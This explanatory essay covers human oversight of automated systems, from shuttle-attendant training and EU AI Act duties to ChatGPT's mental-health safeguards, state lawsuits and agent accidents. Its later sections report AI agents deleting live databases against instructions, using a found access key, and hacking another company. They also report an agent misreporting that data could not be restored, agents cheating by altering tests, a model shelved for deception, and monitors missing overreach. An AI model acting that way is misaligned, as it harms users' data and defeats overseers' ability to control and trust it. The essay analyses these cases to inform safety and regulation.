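Bainbridge argued that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise using it. Experiments mostly support this. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Some saw the adviser fail during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not completely.

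Skitka's team found that training aimed specifically at automation bias also made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from the machine, but didn't help them notice events it had failed to report. Missing unreported events matters most for shuttle attendants, because a shuttle that hasn't detected a pedestrian gives them no instruction at all.

Airlines have practised failures in simulators for longer than any other industry, and their experience shows that predictable practice isn't enough. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came as a surprise. They had learned the correct response but had little practice in recognising when to use it. A later experiment by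 Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots coped better with a surprise if their earlier simulator exercises had been varied and unpredictable.

Feedback works best when a person delivers it. Jennifer Bell and colleagues studied 315 commercial vehicles with devices that recorded harsh manoeuvres. Warning lights in the cab made no clear difference on their own, but when supervisors also coached the drivers, risky behaviour fell significantly more than in the control group. The drivers controlled the vehicles themselves, so the study doesn't show whether coaching keeps people alert while a machine drives.

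Nearly all of this research measures behaviour in tests rather than accidents. One exception is a California trial of more than 5,000 new teenage drivers, sponsored by the US road-safety regulator. Some of the drivers took a short computer course on spotting hidden hazards, and the rest did not. The course didn't reduce crashes overall. Young men who took it had about 23% fewer crashes than those who didn't, but a benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence when there is none overall.

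Training can also do harm if a company uses it to justify removing other safeguards. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, which can worsen the problems they are supposed to solve. Bainbridge gave the example of companies that train operators to follow written instructions, then keep them in the control room to deal with situations the instructions don't cover.

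The shuttle company could use these findings to design its training and a test of whether it works. Attendants would practise on a closed track with dummies, without knowing which runs include a braking failure. Afterwards, a trainer would review the video of each failure with them. For the test, the company would stage a failure for each attendant after several hours of riding without incident. To show with 95% confidence that attendants succeed at least 90% of the time, it would need 29 successes in a row, or 45 out of 46. If attendants fall short, the company has to improve the automatic brake, because more instruction is unlikely to speed up their reactions.

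### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

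Together, the two articles cover most of the premises in the argument for a human supervisor. They don't set a minimum reaction time or success rate, so authorities will have to decide what counts as effective supervision. A provider could easily document that its manual warns about automation bias, but showing how often real users catch the system's errors would be harder and much more informative. For example, an authority could ask a hospital to include results known to be wrong in a test set and report how many its radiologists accept.

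Like the other high-risk duties, these don't apply yet and won't directly cover the shuttles. The 2026 amendment also lets the European Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 covers far more organisations, because it isn't confined to high-risk systems. From February 2025, it required providers and users of AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026, the European Union replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

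Legislators argued that a strict duty doesn't suit every organisation and especially burdens small ones. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements doesn't need the same training as a hospital. The old wording also left employers unsure what "sufficient" meant, and many could have responded by buying a standard course and filing the certificates. The trial in Pakistan suggests that even a 20-hour course leaves physicians vulnerable to wrong advice, so guaranteeing general AI literacy might have prevented few accidents.

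The case against the change is strongest for systems outside the high-risk category. A doctor who consults a general-purpose chatbot may be using a system that Article 26 doesn't cover, in which case Article 4 is the only training duty that applies. Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 won't apply until the end of 2027. A duty to "support" literacy is also hard to enforce, since an employer could show every new employee a ten-minute video and claim to have complied. The Commission originally wanted to remove companies' duty entirely, and the EU's data-protection authorities advised against that in January 2026.

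The old duty wasn't a guarantee either, because it only required organisations to do their best. The change therefore probably makes less difference to safety than either side suggests. Legislators could have kept the light duty for businesses such as bakeries and required more specific training where a mistake could injure someone, such as practice on real examples of the system's errors. That kind of training has the best evidence behind it, and most small companies would still have been exempt from the stricter requirement.

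## Chatbots and agents without a single defined use

The shuttle company knows where its vehicles will drive, what could go wrong there and who will be watching. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot knows little of this in advance, because anyone can use it for almost anything. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, so their mistakes can do damage before a person has read a word. Both kinds of system break assumptions behind the safeguards for vehicles and medical devices:

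| Assumption | Shuttles | General chatbot | Agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are known | Set routes, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h | Any subject, any user, any hour | Any program or account the agent can reach |
| Engineers can list the hazards | Mostly | Depends on what each user brings up | Depends on what each command affects |
| A trained operator supervises | Control-room staff | The user, who may be 14 and in crisis | The user, who may not understand the commands |
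| Stopping is safe | Usually | Refusing can leave someone without help | Stopping halfway can leave data damaged |

### Users in mental distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. It had more than 900 million weekly users by February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than a billion by September, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people a week now show these signs.

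The estimate is rough because the conversations are rare and hard to detect. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

As with the shuttle fleet, a low failure rate still causes harm when exposure is large enough. Each week, 1.5 million people in this state use ChatGPT, which adds up to 78 million person-weeks a year. If its answers contributed to a serious injury or death in one person-week out of 100,000, there would be 780 cases a year. For OpenAI to expect fewer than one case a year, the rate would have to be below 1 in 78 million, and a test with a few thousand conversations is too small to establish that.

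Nobody knows how often ChatGPT contributes to suicides, and counting deaths doesn't reveal it. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. At that rate, roughly 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. A death that follows a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the conversation contributed, although the transcript can be much stronger evidence, for instance if the chatbot helped write a suicide plan. ChatGPT may also prevent some deaths. A 1% change in users' risk would mean about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, which could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

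### A hazard missing from the list

In early 2025 some users had long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged their delusions, an accidental harm that OpenAI's investigators missed. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the investigators were looking for deliberate misuse at the time, namely fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun to search for signs of self-harm or distress.

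That April, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI admitted it had not caught this before the launch, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later reported that safeguards could also weaken over a long conversation, and that its filter had let some content through because it rated the content as less serious than it was. A hazard list entry such as "user asks for a method of suicide" would not have covered a chatbot that gradually agrees more with someone over three hundred messages.

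### The safeguards, and who measured them

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which can alert parents to dangerous conversations. The next month it announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain GPT-5 to recognise distress and refer people to help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17.

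The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched.

| Safeguard | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained GPT-5 | 65% fewer answers on suicide and self-harm that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI |
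| Retrained GPT-5 | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in hard cases | Clinicians working with OpenAI |
| Summaries of earlier conversations | Safe answers on suicide and self-harm "improved by 39%" | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Missed more than one in four crisis referrals that it should have made | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts | Youth AI Safety Institute |

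The retraining probably made ChatGPT's answers better. The clinicians' ratings are consistent with OpenAI's measurements, and researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, also found the new model much improved in simulated crises. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so experts often disagree about what a good answer is. All of these tests also measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether fewer people came to harm.

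The 39% is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. Safe answers could have risen from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%, and the remaining danger would be much greater in the first case.

OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Many would have stopped anyway, and OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but is little evidence about the few in the most danger.

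OpenAI disputes the test of parental alerts. It said most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active, which can take several hours (AsiaOne, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, a parent who links an account on the evening of a crisis could wait hours for protection. The delay also doesn't explain the missed referrals, which don't depend on a parent's account. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

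Other companies' models have similar weaknesses. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six models with 300 role plays designed by clinicians. The models generally handled explicit talk of suicide better than ambiguous signs. Chatbots can miss such signs, just as the shuttles' detector can miss a person in a dark coat at dusk.

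Age limits are the closest ChatGPT has to operating conditions, and software has to detect when a user is outside them. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. It acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days.

### Refusing to answer

Refusing and stopping when it detects danger, as a shuttle does, works for a chatbot when a user asks for a method of suicide, but it can cause harm in other cases. A parent who asks at midnight how much paracetamol is safe for a feverish child may guess if the chatbot refuses. A suicidal person who finally talks about it, and gets a telephone number and a closed conversation, may not tell anyone else.

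Researchers don't know whether it is safer for a chatbot to keep talking with someone in a mental health crisis or to end the conversation and insist that they contact a crisis service. Continuing might support the person until a human can help, but ending the conversation might be more responsible because the software can't make sure anyone is safe. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that two usually invited the person to keep talking, while the other four rarely or never did.

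Calling in a human also gets harder as the number of users grows. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1.5 million people a week, OpenAI would need 6,250 full-time reviewers, and several times as many if most of the filter's alarms were false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up. Alerts to parents or a trusted friend avoid this bottleneck, but they rely on untrained people, and some teenagers are in danger from their parents.

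### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports that Texas has sued too.

The eight states allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The complaints also allege that OpenAI tested its models too little and that users can easily get around some of its safeguards. The states argue that the harm was foreseeable,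 according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The complaints may describe an older product, since all the incidents in them could predate the teen version, which OpenAI launched in August.

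The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI itself published some of the facts, including the 0.15% estimate and the failures in long conversations, so these don't depend on the outcome. They make it hard to argue that nobody could foresee harm to distressed users, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused any particular death, that OpenAI misled the public, or that its safeguards were inadequate for what it knew at the time.

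### Agents that delete data or exceed their instructions

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Other agents have made similar mistakes:

- In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services in China was down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes and that it decided to delete and rebuild the system. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI.
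- In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.
- In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, ran into a problem with a password. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database.

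A more serious case came to light in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says a review of what it calls "misaligned models" has found no comparable incident since. The states cite the incident in their lawsuits, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Like the reports in the AI Incident Database, these cases show what can happen but not how often.

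### Permissions, backups and confirmation

Limiting an agent's permissions is close to removing the hazard. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its task. The Replit, Amazon and PocketOS accidents all required access that the task didn't need. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, and Amazon by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The PocketOS agent found a key on its own, though, so the company also has to limit what each key can do. An agent still needs some access to be useful, as Yue's agent did to tidy an inbox.

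Backups make a deletion less severe, but they can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Lemkin got his data back by restoring an earlier version. PocketOS's hosting company kept the backups in the same place as the data, so one command deleted both, a common-cause failure. The hosting company eventually recovered the data.

Confirmation means the agent asks the user before doing something irreversible. OpenAI tested this in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Without safeguards, an early version made 13 mistakes in 100 ordinary tasks, and five were serious or hard to reverse, such as an email to the wrong person. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. That would prevent most such mistakes if users read the requests, but the test didn't measure whether they do.

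Asking users to approve an agent's actions may not be a reliable safeguard. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop paying attention, like the attendant on a shuttle that has always braked by itself. Anthropic therefore built a second model that checks each action. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

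Yue's instruction to wait, by contrast, failed because the conversation grew so long that the agent's software compressed it and lost the instruction. A rule in a prompt doesn't prevent the model from breaking it. If the email program itself had blocked deletions until Yue clicked a button, losing the instruction wouldn't have mattered.

The case for permissions is the strongest because they work even when both the agent and its user make a mistake. All of this evidence comes from individual accidents and developers' own tests. To measure how permissions affect accidents, a large company could randomly choose half of its teams to get agents with narrow permissions, then count how often each half had to restore lost data.

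### What a cheating rate says about harm

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. An agent that can't repair a program might cheat by altering the test that checks it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

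Cheating is a kind of precursor event. An agent that ignores a rule to finish a test may ignore one to finish a real job, so a buyer who plans to give an agent broad permissions has good reason to prefer one with a cheating rate of 0.8% to one with a rate of 50.9%. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, unless Gray Swan ran each scenario only a few times.

Small differences in score mean less. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs in every scenario. The first model might still be safe for a company that never uses it for that kind of task.

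The rates also don't measure harm, which depends on how many tasks the agent does, how often it has an opportunity to cheat, and what happens when it does. If people used the 0.8% model for a hundred times as many tasks as the 50.9% model, it would cheat more often in total. A false test result may waste an afternoon, or it may hide a fault in an insulin pump. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that was trying to fix a problem, not to cheat, so a model with a perfect score could still cause the same kind of accident.

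### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

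OpenAI based this decision on how it expected the model to behave, before the public could use it. Poor behaviour in tests was reason enough to hold the model back, much as an aircraft maker must redesign a part that could fail catastrophically even if it never has. In April 2025, OpenAI had released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update and withdrawn it only after people had used it. Holding a model back prevents that exposure and doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm after release.

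The decision is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop a commercially valuable release, but weaker evidence that they will do so reliably. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and could have made an exception, and outsiders don't know how close to the limit earlier models came. OpenAI also gave up little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The standard would be harder to uphold if a model still failed after a year of work while competitors were selling similar ones.

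### Regulating uses or systems

Lawmakers can regulate each use of these systems or require safeguards for the general system. The case for regulating uses is that risk depends on the setting. The same model can write a birthday poem and suggest a dose of insulin, but only the second use needs clinical trials. A hospital that adopts a model for dosing can also restore most of the missing assumptions by restricting the model to certain drugs, listing the hazards, training the nurses and making "call the pharmacist" the safe state. The developer can't do this for every hospital, and applying a rule strict enough for insulin dosing to every use would make harmless ones, such as writing poems, far too expensive.

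People in distress talk to ChatGPT because it is available, though nobody adopted it as a suicide counsellor. Rules based on a list of uses therefore make no hospital or employer responsible for those conversations. As a general-purpose tool, ChatGPT can also fall outside the EU's list of high-risk uses.

The best argument for regulating the system is that only the developer can retrain the model, see patterns of failure across millions of conversations and correct every copy it runs within days. Companies that build products on the model can't repair a fault in it, and each may see too few failures to notice one. Some laws already take this approach. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's newer foreseeable-outcome test also applies to whole systems.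 California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, defines them largely by whether they can meet a user's social needs and requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

Critics can object that a general duty to "make the system safe" is impossible to check when nobody can list what the system will do. This is a good objection, and the safety cases for frontier models have already run into it. It is much weaker against a duty that names the hazard. A regulator could require developers to publish how often their models fail to refer users in crisis to help, let outsiders repeat the test, and require agents to run with narrow permissions unless the user widens them.

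Developers should be responsible for hazards that occur in every use, such as distress and deleted data, and whoever chose the setting should be responsible for hazards that depend on it. Lawmakers could apply the developer's duties only above a certain number of users. Each week, 1.5 million ChatGPT users, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal planning, while at the same rate a service with 10,000 users would have about 15. A threshold based only on size would miss a small companion app whose lonely teenage users talk to it for five hours a day, so the time each person spends should count as well.
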